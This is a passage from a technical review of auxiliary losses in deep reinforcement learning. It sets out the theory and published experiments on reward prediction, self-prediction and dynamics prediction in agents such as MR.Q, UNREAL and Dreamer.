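MR.Q, whose encoders learn only from predictions, starts from this linear theory but doesn't follow it exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues first consider features of a state and action, z(s,a), that linearly predict the reward and the features of the next state-action pair, z(s′,a′). They prove that the value is then linear in z(s,a), up to an error limited by how accurate the two predictions are.

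Training on this target has two drawbacks. The next action a′ comes from the policy, so the target changes whenever the policy does. Training the features on both sides of the prediction can also lead to trivial solutions, especially when reward is sparse. MR.Q therefore predicts only the features of the next state, z(s′), and computes that target with an older copy of the encoder.

The derivation above no longer works after this change because it applies W repeatedly, which requires W to turn features into the same kind of features a step later. MR.Q's linear layer instead turns state–action features into state features, so the agent has to choose another action and run the non-linear encoder before it can predict again. Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the linear relation to value no longer holds, and that using an older copy of the encoder removes the guarantee that training converges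 to a fixed point.

They replace these guarantees with a weaker one. If z(s,a) determines both the expected reward and the full distribution of z(s′), then the true value of any policy that chooses actions from the state features is a function of z(s,a), possibly a non-linear one. This is why MR.Q has a non-linear value network. Acharjee and Ravindran use the same theorems and relaxation for their 2026 agent.

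The theorem requires the distribution of next features, but MR.Q's squared-error loss trains the model to predict only their average. Suppose one action leads to a feature of −1 or +1 with equal probability, and another always leads to 0. The average is 0 in both cases. If the states at −1 and +1 have value 1 and the state at 0 has value 0, the actions have different values, but the one-step dynamics loss does not train the encoder to distinguish them. Later rewards might, if they fall within MR.Q's five-step sequences.

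A linear value function wouldn't have this problem, because its average depends only on the average features. The problem also disappears when transitions are deterministic, as they are or nearly are in many simulated robot tasks. The theoretical case for MR.Q's exact losses seems noticeably weaker in highly random environments.

### When the predictions are slightly wrong

Trained networks always make some errors. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *DeepMDP*, bound how far these errors can distort the value. A DeepMDP is a small model of the environment that operates on features instead of raw observations. It has a reward loss and a transition loss:

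- L_R is the largest reward error over all states and actions.
- L_P is the largest error in the predicted distribution of next features. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

For a policy that acts on the features, the difference between the true Q and the model's Q is at most

(L_R + γ · K · L_P) / (1 − γ)

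K is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the model's value can change as the features change. To derive the bound, let Δ be the largest value error. In one step, the model's predicted reward can be off by up to L_R and its predicted next features by up to L_P. The feature error changes the next value by up to K · L_P, and errors in later steps add at most Δ. Discounting these last two terms by γ gives Δ ≤ L_R + γKL_P + γΔ, and solving for Δ gives the bound.

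Small reward errors can add up to a large value error. With γ = 0.99, a reward error of 0.01 at every step can produce a value error of 1, even if the next features are always predicted correctly.

The bound can also be very loose. In the four-cell corridor, a representation could map B, C and D to 0 and E to 1. A model could then predict that 0 is followed by 0 or 1 with equal probability, and predict every reward and the end of the episode correctly. Its largest transition error is 0.5, because B and C actually lead to 0 and D leads to 1. Under the model, the merged cells have a value of about 0.82 and E has a value of 1, so K can be as low as 0.18. The bound allows a value error of about 0.82, but the largest actual error is only 0.09, at B.

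Gelada and colleagues derive a similar result for the features themselves. If both losses are zero everywhere, two states with different values under such a policy must have different features, which rules out the merging that reward prediction alone allowed.

These guarantees are useful only if K is small enough, but values often change sharply between similar states. In Pong, moving the paddle by a few pixels can decide whether it hits the ball, so two nearly identical pictures can have very different values. To keep K small, the encoder would have to place them far apart. To guarantee a finite K for the optimal policy, Gelada and colleagues assume that one step of the model never multiplies the distance between nearby features by 1/γ or more, which is about 1.01 when γ = 0.99. They call this assumption relatively strong, although it isn't needed when every episode ends after a limited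 number of steps.

Another difficulty is that L_R and L_P are worst cases over all states, while training measures average losses on the available data. Gelada and colleagues prove a version for averages, but those averages must be taken over the states and actions that the policy visits. Replay data come partly from older policies, and balanced sampling changes the mix further. The average version is also weak for rare states. Its bound on the difference in value between two states divides the error by how often the policy visits each one, so a state visited once in 1,000 steps has its part of the error multiplied by 1,000. Under sparse reward, the states next to the reward may be the rare ones.

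Lyu and colleagues justify their extra loss with the DeepMDP and MR.Q bounds, arguing that predicting features more precisely lowers the bound on value error. This is a reasonable motivation, but a lower bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. In the example where the only feature was V, both predictions were poor but the value was exact.

### Raw observations meet the same conditions

If each observation reveals the full state, it contains everything needed to predict rewards and future observations, so an encoder that copied its input would meet the non-linear conditions above. Gelada and colleagues note that their bounds apply to this case too. The linear condition also has a trivial solution, with a separate feature for every state. Any value function is linear in those features, but the agent then learns nothing about one state from experience in another.

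These theorems can't explain why an agent with auxiliary predictions would learn faster. They establish that a suitable value function exists, but learning speed depends on which states the features treat as similar and how easily a head can fit values using those features.

Nor do they show that gradient descent will find suitable features. Ni and colleagues state that their conditions don't address this problem.

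A result about reward prediction itself illustrates the difference. Ni and colleagues prove that if an encoder supports exact next-feature prediction and the exact optimal Q, it can already predict reward:

expected reward = Q(z,a) − γ · E[max Q(z′,a′)]

At D in the corridor with one exit, Q for stepping right is 0.9 and the highest Q at E is 1, so the reward must be 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. So once Q and the next-feature predictions are exact, a separate reward head requires nothing more of the features. But an agent starts with a wrong Q, and a reward head might help it find the right features sooner. The reward head has a clearer role in MR.Q, because the value loss doesn't train the encoder.

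### Features that work for more than one task

The argument for predicting rewards is stronger when the task changes. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) compares two ways of grouping states, called abstractions. A reward-maximising abstraction keeps enough information to earn the most reward in the current task, while a reward-predictive abstraction keeps enough to predict the expected sequence of rewards after any sequence of actions.

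This is much more demanding than UNREAL's task of predicting the next reward. It resembles MR.Q's multi-step prediction, but with no limit on the number of steps.

The simplest example is a 3 × 3 grid where the agent earns a reward of 1 by moving from the middle column into the right one. Moving right is optimal in every cell, so a reward-maximising abstraction can merge all nine cells into one state. A reward-predictive abstraction can merge the rows but must keep the three columns apart, because the column determines when the reward arrives. If the reward moves to another column, the agent may need to go left in some cells and right in others. The three-column abstraction can still represent the best policy in that case, but the single merged state can't.

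To test this more generally, Lehnert and colleagues tried every way of grouping nine states. They scored each grouping on one task, either by the reward it earned or by how well it predicted reward sequences, then tested the top 5% under each criterion on related tasks. The reward-predictive groupings earned more on average in all three families of tasks: column grids, randomly generated tasks with a shared hidden structure, and grids where the walls and goals moved. In the last family, their advantage shrank when every grouping had to use only three states, because an agent needs to know its position more precisely to navigate such a grid.

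They also tested whether such groupings, or abstractions, speed up learning. An agent learned five maze tasks in a row, each with an irrelevant signal, such as a light that switched on and off at random. With reward-predictive abstractions, it learned to ignore these signals in the first two tasks and then learned the last three faster, even when the maze was a mirror image of the earlier one. With reward-maximising abstractions, it benefited comparably only in the third task, which was identical to the first.

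This is good evidence that reward-predictive groupings transfer better between small tasks that share a structure. It is weaker evidence for auxiliary losses in deep networks, because Lehnert and colleagues found their groupings by exhaustive search or by a method designed for the purpose, and their agents learned values in tables.

*Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains the advantage of reward-predictive features over features trained to predict value. Reward-predictive features encode which states are equivalent, separately from the particular rewards and transitions, so an agent can reuse them when both change.

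The same argument may apply within a single task. As an agent improves, its policy changes, and so does the value function it must learn. Features fitted to the current values may merge states whose values differ under the next policy. Reward-predictive features can be used to predict the value of any policy that acts on them, so they should need less revision as the agent learns.

The benefit depends on what the tasks share. Features that represent columns don't help in a new task organised by rows. More generally, *Reward-Predictive Clustering* (2022) notes that if the information reward-predictive features preserve is irrelevant to the next task, the agent has to return to the original observations and learn a new representation.

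## Theory: how side predictions change features during training

The conditions in the previous section describe features that training could end with. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) studies how features change during training by writing the learning rule as a differential equation and solving it for simplified agents. The solutions show how an encoder can get worse or stop learning while an agent finds no reward, and why only some side tasks prevent this.

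### How errors shrink in a table of values

The simplest case is an agent that follows a fixed policy and stores one value per state in a table V. Let P be the transition matrix, whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′, and let R be the column of expected rewards. If TD updates are small and cover all states evenly, the table changes at the rate

dV/dt = R + γPV − V

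which is the average TD error in each state. The solution is

V(t) = V^π + e^(−t(I − γP)) · (V(0) − V^π)

where V^π is the true value function. Time t is the step size multiplied by the number of updates per state, so with a step size of 0.1, time 10 means 100 updates.

The eigenvectors of P make this formula easier to read. An eigenvector assigns a number to each state so that the average number at the next state is λ times the number at the current one, where λ is the eigenvalue. The part of the initial error along an eigenvector shrinks like e^(−(1 − γλ)t). When λ is close to 1, the next state's estimate has, on average, nearly the same error as the current one, so bootstrapping copies most of the error back into the table. The error along these eigenvectors, the slow directions of the transition matrix, therefore shrinks slowly.

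Suppose an agent moves between two rooms, staying where it is with probability 0.9 and switching with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.9, the error has two parts:

| Part of the error | λ | Decay rate, 1 − 0.9λ | Remaining at time 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared (equal in both rooms) | 1 | 0.1 | 37% |
| Difference (opposite signs) | 0.8 | 0.28 | 6% |

If there is no reward, both true values are 0. Estimates that start at 1 and 0 reach about 0.21 and 0.15 by time 10. The second estimate was correct at the start, and TD learning made it wrong by bootstrapping from the first. The remaining error is almost equal in the two rooms.

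With K tables that start from different random values, the errors together line up with the K slowest directions. So TD learning puts information about transitions into the value estimates even when every reward is zero. (Lyle and Rowland rank the eigenvalues by absolute size, but the decay rate also depends on the sign. With γ = 0.9, an eigenvalue of −0.9 gives a rate of 1.81, much faster than the 0.55 for an eigenvalue of 0.5.)

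Monte Carlo learning, which moves each estimate towards complete observed returns, gives a different path:

dV/dt = V^π − V

Every part of the error now shrinks like e^(−t). Estimates that start at 1 and 0 stay in that proportion as they shrink, so the remaining error contains no information about how the agent moves between rooms. Monte Carlo learning also looks much faster here, but only because the equation leaves out the randomness of real returns.

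Methods that add up n real rewards before bootstrapping fall between the two. They have the same slow directions, with decay rates of 1 − (γλ)ⁿ. In the two-room example with n = 3, the shared part decays at a rate of 0.27 and the difference at 0.63, so when the shared part is down to 37%, the difference is at 10% instead of 6%.

### Why zero reward can stop features from learning

In a deep network, the agent learns the features and the head's weights together. Write V = Φw, where each row of Φ holds one state's features and w holds the weights of a linear value head. Both learn from the same TD error, δ = R + γPΦw − Φw:

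dΦ/dt = α · δwᵀ

dw/dt = β · Φᵀδ

The constants α and β are learning rates. The features change in proportion to the head's weights, so they stop changing if those weights reach zero. When there is no reward, zero weights are also a perfect solution, because they correctly predict 0 everywhere. Lyle and Rowland point out that under sparse reward an agent may reach this solution and stop updating its features.

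A single state that always leads back to itself is enough to show the effect. With one feature φ, no reward, γ = 0.9 and both learning rates at 1, the equations become dφ/dt = −0.1φw² and dw/dt = −0.1φ²w. The squares of φ and w fall at the same rate, so φ² − w² stays constant. If φ starts at 1 and w at 0.5, w goes to 0 and φ falls to √0.75, or about 0.87. The value error is then zero, but the feature is still close to its random starting point.

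This halt can end when a reward appears. δ is then no longer zero, so the head's weights start to grow and the features can change again. But the encoder has learned very little from the agent's earlier experience. An ordinary reward head has the same problem.

### Many heads on one encoder

Giving the encoder more value heads might keep its features changing. Lyle and Rowland analyse an ensemble of M heads that all predict the same return from the same features, each with its own random weights. The joint equations are hard to solve, so they fix the head weights at their initial values and let M grow without limit. The effects of the individual weights then average out, and with zero reward the features follow

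dΦ/dt = −(I − γP)Φ

Each feature now behaves like the value table above. In the two rooms, the shared part of the features falls to 37% of its initial size by time 10, and the difference between rooms falls to 6%. By time 50, the shared part is below 1% and the difference is below a millionth. The features line up with the slow directions, but they also shrink to zero, which is a form of representation collapse. In exact arithmetic, a new head could undo the shrinkage with enormous weights, but a head that learns by gradient descent would barely change because its gradient is proportional to the features.

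If there is reward, the outcome depends on how the designer scales the ensemble. If the initial weights have variance 1/M, the features converge to random multiples of the true value function, so they all carry the same information. If the initial weights have variance 1 and the learning rate is divided by M, the positive and negative weights cancel in the reward term, and the features shrink to zero even though the agent is receiving reward. Adding more copies of the same task is therefore not a reliable way to get richer features.

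Random cumulants avoid this collapse. Each head learns the value function of its own randomly generated reward, so the targets give the features something to represent even when the real reward is always zero. In the limit of many heads, the features converge to

Φ = (I − γP)⁻¹Z

where Z is a matrix of random numbers. Each feature is then the value function of a random reward. In the two rooms, the inverse matrix multiplies the shared part of Z by 1/0.1 = 10 and the difference by 1/0.28 ≈ 3.6. The slow direction is still larger, but the features keep the two rooms apart.

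Lyle and Rowland also prove that if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the leading directions of (I − γP)⁻¹ are, on average, the best features for expressing the value of an unknown reward. Because random cumulants prevent collapse, Lyle and Rowland also tried them on Atari games with sparse reward, generally with good results.

Setting γ to 0 turns the value heads into reward heads and removes P from the equations. When the reward is zero, the features of an ensemble of reward heads shrink equally fast in every direction. When it is nonzero and the weights have variance 1/M, the features converge to multiples of the reward. So in this model, predicting the next reward adds no information about transitions beyond what the reward contains.

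### Heads for several discount factors

Lyle and Rowland prove that, in the many-heads limit with equal numbers of heads for each discount factor, the features change as if every head used the average discount. Each group of heads contributes its share of −(I − γᵢP)Φ, and because γᵢ enters this expression linearly, the sum depends only on the average. Using different discounts therefore doesn't produce more varied features in this limit, even though the heads predict over different time spans.

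This also applies to a mixture of reward and value heads. Suppose the first room gives a reward of 1 per step and the second gives 0. Half of the heads predict the next reward, which is equivalent to γ = 0, and the other half predict the value with γ = 0.9, so the average discount is 0.45.

| Target | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Next reward, γ = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value, γ = 0.45 | 1.69 | 0.13 |
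| Value, γ = 0.9 | 6.79 | 3.21 |

All the features become multiples of the middle row. Neither of the other rows is a multiple of it, so a linear head can't predict the reward or the value exactly from these features.

The averaging goes away if the two groups of heads start with weights in orthogonal subspaces. For example, the reward heads could read only the first half of the features and the value heads only the second half. Each half then converges to its own target, and the network as a whole represents both. However, the reward heads no longer shape the features that the value heads use, so they can help only a policy, or another head, that reads both halves.

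Similarly, when the reward is zero, prediction heads for several policies change the features as if they were all predicting the value of the average policy.

### Which simplifications matter

The many-heads results depend on four main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and each state's features can change independently of the others.
- The policy is fixed.
- The number of heads is infinite.
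- The head weights stay at their random starting values.

Lyle and Rowland tested the last two by solving the equations numerically for a four-room grid with 105 cells, using 10 features and no reward. With a single head, the features mostly stayed where they started. With 20 or 200 fixed heads, they approached smooth eigenvectors, which change gradually from cell to cell, as the theory predicts. When the heads also learned, the features at first resembled smooth eigenvectors but later converged to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, in which neighbouring cells tend to have opposite signs. Lyle and Rowland do not explain why. When the heads learn, the fixed-head equations may therefore describe the features well early in training but not at the end.

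Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, study the opposite extreme, where the heads learn so fast that they always fit as well as the current features allow. The TD error is then uncorrelated with every feature, since otherwise a head could reduce it further. Each update therefore moves the features at right angles to all the current features. This rotates them without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so they can't collapse.

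With zero reward, however, the best head weights are exactly zero, so fast heads prevent collapse only by leaving the features unchanged. In practice, when Tang and Munos raised the heads' learning rate in a deep agent, performance usually got worse, because the heads removed errors that the encoder could have learned from.

Fewer heads may be needed when their cumulants are random. In simulations by Tang and Munos, 8 random rewards were enough to learn good features for environments with 30 states, although the agent had only two features per state. But for Monte Carlo training, a theoretical bound in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Le Lan, Tu and colleagues, 2023) requires on the order of 100 more heads than features to bring its error below 0.1.

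Le Lan and colleagues also qualify the contrast between TD and Monte Carlo learning. A single value table picks up no transition structure during Monte Carlo training, but an encoder trained to predict many Monte Carlo values does, because those values depend on the transitions. With one cumulant per state, the encoder learns the leading singular vectors of (I − γP)⁻¹, while TD learning tends towards the slow eigenvectors. These two sets of vectors are the same if P is symmetric, as it is in the two-room example.

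The theory also becomes more complicated when P has complex eigenvalues. For example, if an agent moves around three states in a circle, two features trained by TD learning keep rotating instead of converging. Le Lan and colleagues prove that this doesn't harm the main value function, because the features are equally useful at every point of the rotation.

The remaining two assumptions are harder to remove. The equations treat each picture's features separately, but in a real encoder a gradient from one picture also changes the features of similar pictures. They also assume a fixed policy, but the policy changes as the agent improves. Lyle and Rowland studied the effect of changing policies on a chain of 30 states. They took features from one policy and measured how well those features could express the values of other policies in a sequence of improvements. The features that random cumulants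 lead to generally transferred better than slow eigenvectors or random features, but less well as the policies grew further apart. When the current value function was added to each set of features, the slow eigenvectors were best for the next policy.

### Predicting features or observations

MR.Q's prediction of the next step's features is a form of self-prediction. Constant features would satisfy it perfectly, so it is surprising that self-prediction works at all. *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives an explanation like the one for fast value heads. If the predictor always fits the current features as well as possible, and a stop-gradient blocks updates through the target, the features can only rotate. In small random environments, features started to become copies of each other when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient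 or added noise to the predictor.

These conditions hold only approximately in real networks. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the usual precautions did not keep features diverse enough, and adds a separate loss to encourage diversity.

Adding a reward loss to self-prediction can also keep features from collapsing. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (2025) trained an encoder on pictures of zero to eight objects, with a reward of 1 for one particular count and 0 for the others. Self-prediction alone collapsed all the pictures into one cluster, and reward prediction alone separated them only coarsely. Together they produced nine clusters, one for each count, because counts with the same reward can lead to different rewards later.

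*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) compares self-prediction with observation reconstruction, in which a decoder predicts the next observation from the features. The paper studies a linear network whose k features per state are too few to represent everything, and whose predictor learns much faster than its encoder.

When used alone, reconstruction learns the top k singular vectors of the transition matrix P, which give the best k-feature approximation of P. Self-prediction tends towards the k eigenvectors of P that decay most slowly, at least when all eigenvalues are positive. The singular vectors are generally the better choice if the reward is unknown, so reconstruction should work better than self-prediction when each is used alone.

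The ranking reverses when the encoder also learns from the TD loss. Any set of k eigenvectors is a resting point of self-prediction, meaning that its gradient is zero there. If the reward is a combination of at most k eigenvectors, some resting point includes all of them. The features at that point can express the value function exactly, so it is also a resting point of the TD loss.

With reconstruction, the features can settle only on the leading singular vectors. At an exact value function the TD gradient is zero, so training on the combined loss can stop there only if the reconstruction gradient is also zero. If the eigenvectors that make up the reward lie outside the leading singular vectors, the reconstruction gradient is not zero there, so training ends at a less accurate value function.

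This argument proves that self-prediction and TD learning can share a perfect solution, but not that training will find it. Most of self-prediction's stationary points are unstable when it is the only loss, and Voelcker and colleagues leave open whether the TD loss makes the shared solution stable.

The linear analysis also assumes a fixed policy and a model that predicts the next features without the action as an input. In *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning*, Khetarpal, Guo and colleagues object that practical agents condition these predictions on actions.

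### What distractions change

A distraction is a part of the environment that changes independently and doesn't affect reward. Suppose the two rooms also contain a light that stays on or off with probability 0.99 at each step. There are now four states, and the eigenvalues of the combined transition matrix are products of those for the room and the light:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1 |
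| Light on or off | 0.98 |
| First or second room | 0.8 |
| Room and light together | 0.784 |

With two features, self-prediction alone keeps the constant and the light because these are the slowest patterns. Reconstruction alone keeps the same two because this matrix is symmetric. If the reward depends only on the room, the best a linear value head can do with these features is give every state the same value. Voelcker and colleagues prove a general version of this result for distractions that change more slowly than the part of the environment that determines reward.

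When the TD loss is added to self-prediction, the features can settle on the constant and the room pattern, because this pair is also a resting point and represents the value exactly. Reconstruction still pushes the features towards the light, which explains more of the next observation.

Voelcker and colleagues tested these predictions with neural networks on MinAtar, five small games modelled on Atari, using 30 runs per setting. As a side task, self-prediction beat reconstruction in three of the five games. When each was used alone, reconstruction did significantly better, and self-prediction learned no useful features in several games. Both results fit the theory. One exception was Seaquest, the game with the sparsest reward, where reconstruction did much better alone than in combination with the TD loss. Self-prediction alone also did much better on 15 simulated control tasks than in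 the games, perhaps because those tasks have dense rewards.

The distraction results were less clear. Adding random noise to the MinAtar observations gave self-prediction a small advantage in some games. Adding two moving copies of another game gave no method a clear advantage and prevented any learning in several cases. With a comparable distraction on the control tasks, agents learned anything useful in only 7 of 15. Self-prediction seemed to be best in three of those 7 and fell behind in one.

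Another prediction largely failed in the MinAtar tests. In the linear theory, multiplying the observation by an invertible matrix leaves the solutions of self-prediction and TD learning essentially unchanged, but in the tests it badly hurt every method, including self-prediction. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that this is partly because convolutional layers rely on neighbouring pixels being related, which the linear model leaves out.

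The two tasks can be combined. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) trains an encoder on both, and the combination beat either one alone on some simulated control problems.

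## Experiments that add or remove reward prediction

The most direct way to measure how much reward prediction helps an agent is to run an ablation, training the agent with and without the reward loss while keeping everything else the same, and compare the returns. Few published experiments do exactly that. Some add or remove reward prediction together with another loss, and others compare it only with other auxiliary tasks.

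The experiments from 2016 to 2023 used agents that newer ones have since outperformed, so their scores are out of date. The experiments still matter because they include comparisons missing from the 2025 and 2026 experiments on MR.Q.

### How much of UNREAL's gain came from reward prediction

In 2016, Jaderberg and colleagues tested UNREAL on 13 levels of Labyrinth. Depending on the level, the agent collects fruit, finds goals in fixed or newly generated mazes, or tags computer-controlled opponents with a laser. For each level, they trained agents with 50 random settings of the learning rate and the entropy cost, which controls how random the policy stays. They averaged the three best runs and reported the average as a percentage of an expert human's score.

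UNREAL, which extends the A3C agent, raised the mean score from A3C's 54% to 87% and the median from 45% to 92%. On average it reached A3C's best score about ten times faster. The largest speed-up was 18-fold, in a maze whose goal moves between episodes. A3C never learned one fruit-gathering level, so no speed-up could be calculated for it.

Averaging the best three of 50 runs shows what a well-tuned agent can do, but it could hide the fact that a method usually fails. That doesn't seem to be the case for UNREAL, which also did better than A3C over the full set of runs. Each of its auxiliary tasks also made A3C less sensitive to hyperparameters.

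Reward prediction's contribution is harder to determine because UNREAL also adds value replay and pixel control. Jaderberg and colleagues trained partial versions of the agent and found that each auxiliary task substantially improved A3C, with further gains when they combined tasks. This is good evidence that reward prediction helped. But they state scores only for A3C and the full agent, and their level-by-level comparison includes only one partial version, which combines reward prediction with value replay. That comparison can show what pixel control adds to the other two tasks, but not what reward prediction adds to value replay. UNREAL's gain of 33 percentage points over A3C therefore shouldn't be credited to reward prediction alone.

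In the results on 57 Atari games, the effect of reward prediction also can't be separated from that of value replay. Jaderberg and colleagues compared A3C, UNREAL, and UNREAL without pixel control, so each agent had either both of these tasks or neither. The full UNREAL agent averaged 880% of human performance, but its median was 250%, because very high scores in some games pulled up the mean.

A3C learns from each step once and then discards it, while UNREAL's auxiliary tasks reuse stored steps. Part of the benefit of reward prediction could therefore come from the extra training on old experience, whatever the target. A fairer control would give A3C the same number of extra updates on a target unrelated to reward. Pixel control comes close to this, and it also helped, so at least some of UNREAL's gain doesn't depend on predicting reward.

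### Pre-training on random play

Shelhamer and colleagues better isolated the effect of the learned features by training on a side task only before reinforcement learning began. In each of six Atari games, they collected 100,000 transitions from an agent that acted at random and trained an encoder on the side task. They then replaced the side task's head with new policy and value outputs and trained the whole network with A3C for 60 million updates. The side loss could therefore affect the agent only through its starting weights, and they did not have to choose how heavily to weight the side loss against the reinforcement learning loss.

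They tried reward prediction, inverse dynamics (working out which action the agent took) and a dynamics task in which the network had to spot an observation that didn't belong in a sequence. They also tried a variational autoencoder, which compresses each observation and reconstructs it. Here are the final returns as percentages of those of an agent without pre-training:

| Pre-training task | Pong | Q*bert | Seaquest | Space Invaders | BeamRider | Breakout |
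|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 100 | 101 | 100 | 91 | 97 | 96 |
| Dynamics | 99 | 105 | 101 | 102 | 61 | 37 |
| Inverse dynamics | 100 | 97 | 101 | 100 | 96 | 102 |
| All three | 101 | 111 | 102 | 105 | 99 | 110 |
| Autoencoder | 100 | 82 | 99 | 107 | 51 | 62 |

Reward pre-training never raised the final return by more than 1%, and it averaged 97.5% over the six games. It caused no large losses, unlike the dynamics task, which lost most of the return in Breakout. The two tasks combined averaged about 105%.

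Lange, Krystiniak and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments*, read these results less favourably and remark that the combination never clearly beat the best individual task. Its largest leads over the best of its component tasks were 8 points in Breakout and 6 in Q*bert. Their caution seems right, since each condition had only three runs. The combination's main advantage may be that it showed no serious weakness in any game.

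Pre-training sped up learning more than it raised final returns. Scores with combined pre-training were 1.3 times the baseline's when averaged over all of training, and 2.7 times the baseline's over the first 10 million updates. This looks more like learning similar features sooner than learning better ones. However, 60 million updates can overwrite much of what the encoder learned in pre-training, so equal final returns don't prove that the initial features were equally good.

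Shelhamer and colleagues also trained the side tasks jointly with reinforcement learning on Pong, using fresh experience from the current policy. Every task, including reward prediction, helped more this way than as pre-training. Inverse dynamics failed as pre-training but beat the baseline when trained jointly. They conclude that the benefit of following the policy as it changes outweighs any interference between the losses.

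This is plausible, but joint training both supplied data from the current policy and kept the auxiliary loss active throughout. Training jointly on a fixed set of random transitions would separate the two effects. Pong is also a limited test because the baseline already reached the maximum score of 21, so only the speed of learning could improve.

### Reward against dynamics as the target

Both of these studies used images, which require a lot of processing by an encoder. Lange and colleagues tested five simulated control tasks in which the agent instead receives a list of measurements, such as angles and velocities. The list has 3 numbers for a pendulum, 11 for a hopping leg, 17 for a two-legged runner, 31 for a robot arm and 292 for a humanoid.

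They trained a separate encoder to predict one of three targets: the next reward, the next observation, or the difference between the next and current observations. They first trained the encoder on 1,000 random steps for the pendulum and 10,000 for the other tasks. They then alternated between training the encoder and the agent, freezing the weights of one while training the other, so the agent's losses never changed the encoder. The agent used TD3 or SAC, two standard algorithms for continuous actions, and each experiment had five random seeds.

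Reward prediction was the weakest of the three targets. It did about as well as the others in the simpler tasks, where none of the targets made much difference, but fell behind quickly in the more complex ones. The two dynamics targets performed about equally well.

Reward prediction failed most clearly on the robot arm task. The arm has to hit a puck so that it slides to a goal out of reach, and the reward is minus the distance between puck and goal. This reward is dense, meaning nonzero at almost every step, but it stays constant until the arm touches the puck, so reward prediction learned nothing useful. Plain TD3 also failed, but TD3 with either dynamics target solved the task at least partially. SAC showed no comparable improvement.

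Lange and colleagues repeated the robot-arm experiment with hindsight experience replay, which copies old episodes and changes their rewards as if the agent had done well. Predicting reward then worked as well as predicting the other targets. This suggests that the constant reward had caused the failure, but the evidence is limited because TD3 gained nothing from any of the side tasks with hindsight replay. SAC did better on average with a side task, mainly because two of its five runs without one never learned.

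Lange and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the weakness of reward prediction:

- Reward is a single number, so it can't carry as much information as a whole observation.
- It carries a different kind of information. Facts about how the environment changes are much harder to extract from rewards than from observations.
- The agent already learns from reward, which makes a reward target partly redundant.

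The paper doesn't test these explanations, which would require a closer look at the features. Network size can't explain why reward prediction ranked below the two dynamics tasks, because all three used the same architecture. The encoder did give TD3 and SAC a much wider input, which could by itself have improved on the plain agents, and it roughly doubled or tripled training time.

### Removing losses from MR.Q

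The experiments on MR.Q start from an agent that already has both kinds of prediction. Fujimoto and colleagues varied its design on four benchmarks, with five seeds per variation. Gym and the DeepMind Control suite (DMC) contain simulated robots, and the agent controls the DMC robots either from measurements or from images. The other benchmark is Atari. The table gives the average change in performance compared with the standard MR.Q:

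| Change to MR.Q | Gym | DMC, measurements | DMC, images | Atari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train the encoder with the value loss instead of the three predictions | −0.56 | −0.19 | −0.07 | −0.78 |
| Use squared error for reward | +0.10 | −0.06 | −0.05 | −0.79 |
| Predict one step ahead instead of five | +0.07 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.33 |

The units differ between benchmarks. A change of 1 equals TD3's score on Gym, 1,000 points of return on DMC (the maximum per episode), and human-level performance on Atari.

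Replacing the reward, dynamics and termination losses with the value loss hurt performance on every benchmark. The design study has no version that removes only the reward loss, so this result supports using the three losses together but doesn't show how much reward prediction contributes.

The squared-error result is less direct evidence. On Atari, changing only the reward loss to squared error hurt performance as much as removing all three predictions. Perhaps the encoder depends heavily on accurate reward prediction in these games. Or squared error on large rewards may have produced gradients that overwhelmed the dynamics loss and damaged the features, in which case the agent might have done better with no reward loss. Testing the agent on Atari without the reward loss would distinguish between these explanations.

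In Gym, squared error seemed to help slightly, but the reported interval, −0.02 to 0.19, includes zero. The contrast with Atari is still large enough to show that a result on one benchmark may not hold on another.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* fills part of the gap for one task. The agent uses flaps and a thruster to keep a spacecraft at the angles that its guidance system requests. At each step the reward is close to 1 if all three angles are right and falls towards 0 as the errors grow, minus a cost for using the controls. These are the returns after 2.4 million training steps:

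| Losses that train the encoder | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 2,987 ± 277 |
| Dynamics and termination | 10,455 ± 212 |
| Reward and termination | 10,630 ± 193 |
| All three | 10,492 ± 181 |

Either the reward loss or the dynamics loss was enough. The small differences among the last three rows mean little, because each row comes from a single training run. The ± figures give the spread over ten test episodes of one trained agent and do not measure variation between training runs. The drop to 2,987 is far too large for that variation to matter much.

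Performance also dropped when Fujimoto and colleagues removed the predictions in their design study, but there the value loss trained the encoder instead. In the spacecraft experiment, nothing trained the encoder, so the policy and value function had to use random features. The low return therefore shows that MR.Q needs a trained encoder here, but not that predictions train it better than the value loss would.

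Reward prediction's success on this task is also unsurprising, because the observation directly includes the errors in the three angles and the reward depends mostly on those errors. Features that predict reward must therefore represent the errors the agent has to correct. MR.Q's five-step reward prediction also requires the model to learn how actions change those errors, even without a separate dynamics loss.

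This may explain why the result differs from that of Lange and colleagues, who also used measurements and a separate encoder but predicted only the next reward. The spacecraft paper warns that tasks with sparse reward might behave differently. It also kept the termination loss in both single-loss versions and didn't test that loss alone. However, removing the loss from a similar agent made no difference in Lyu and colleagues' experiments.

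### Reward gradients and image gradients

Dreamer agents allow a cleaner test of whether reward prediction improves features. Each agent learns a world model that predicts future features and rewards, then trains its policy on sequences the model generates. Removing the reward predictor would leave the policy with nothing to maximise, but researchers can put a stop-gradient between the predictor and the features. The predictor then still supplies rewards but no longer shapes the features.

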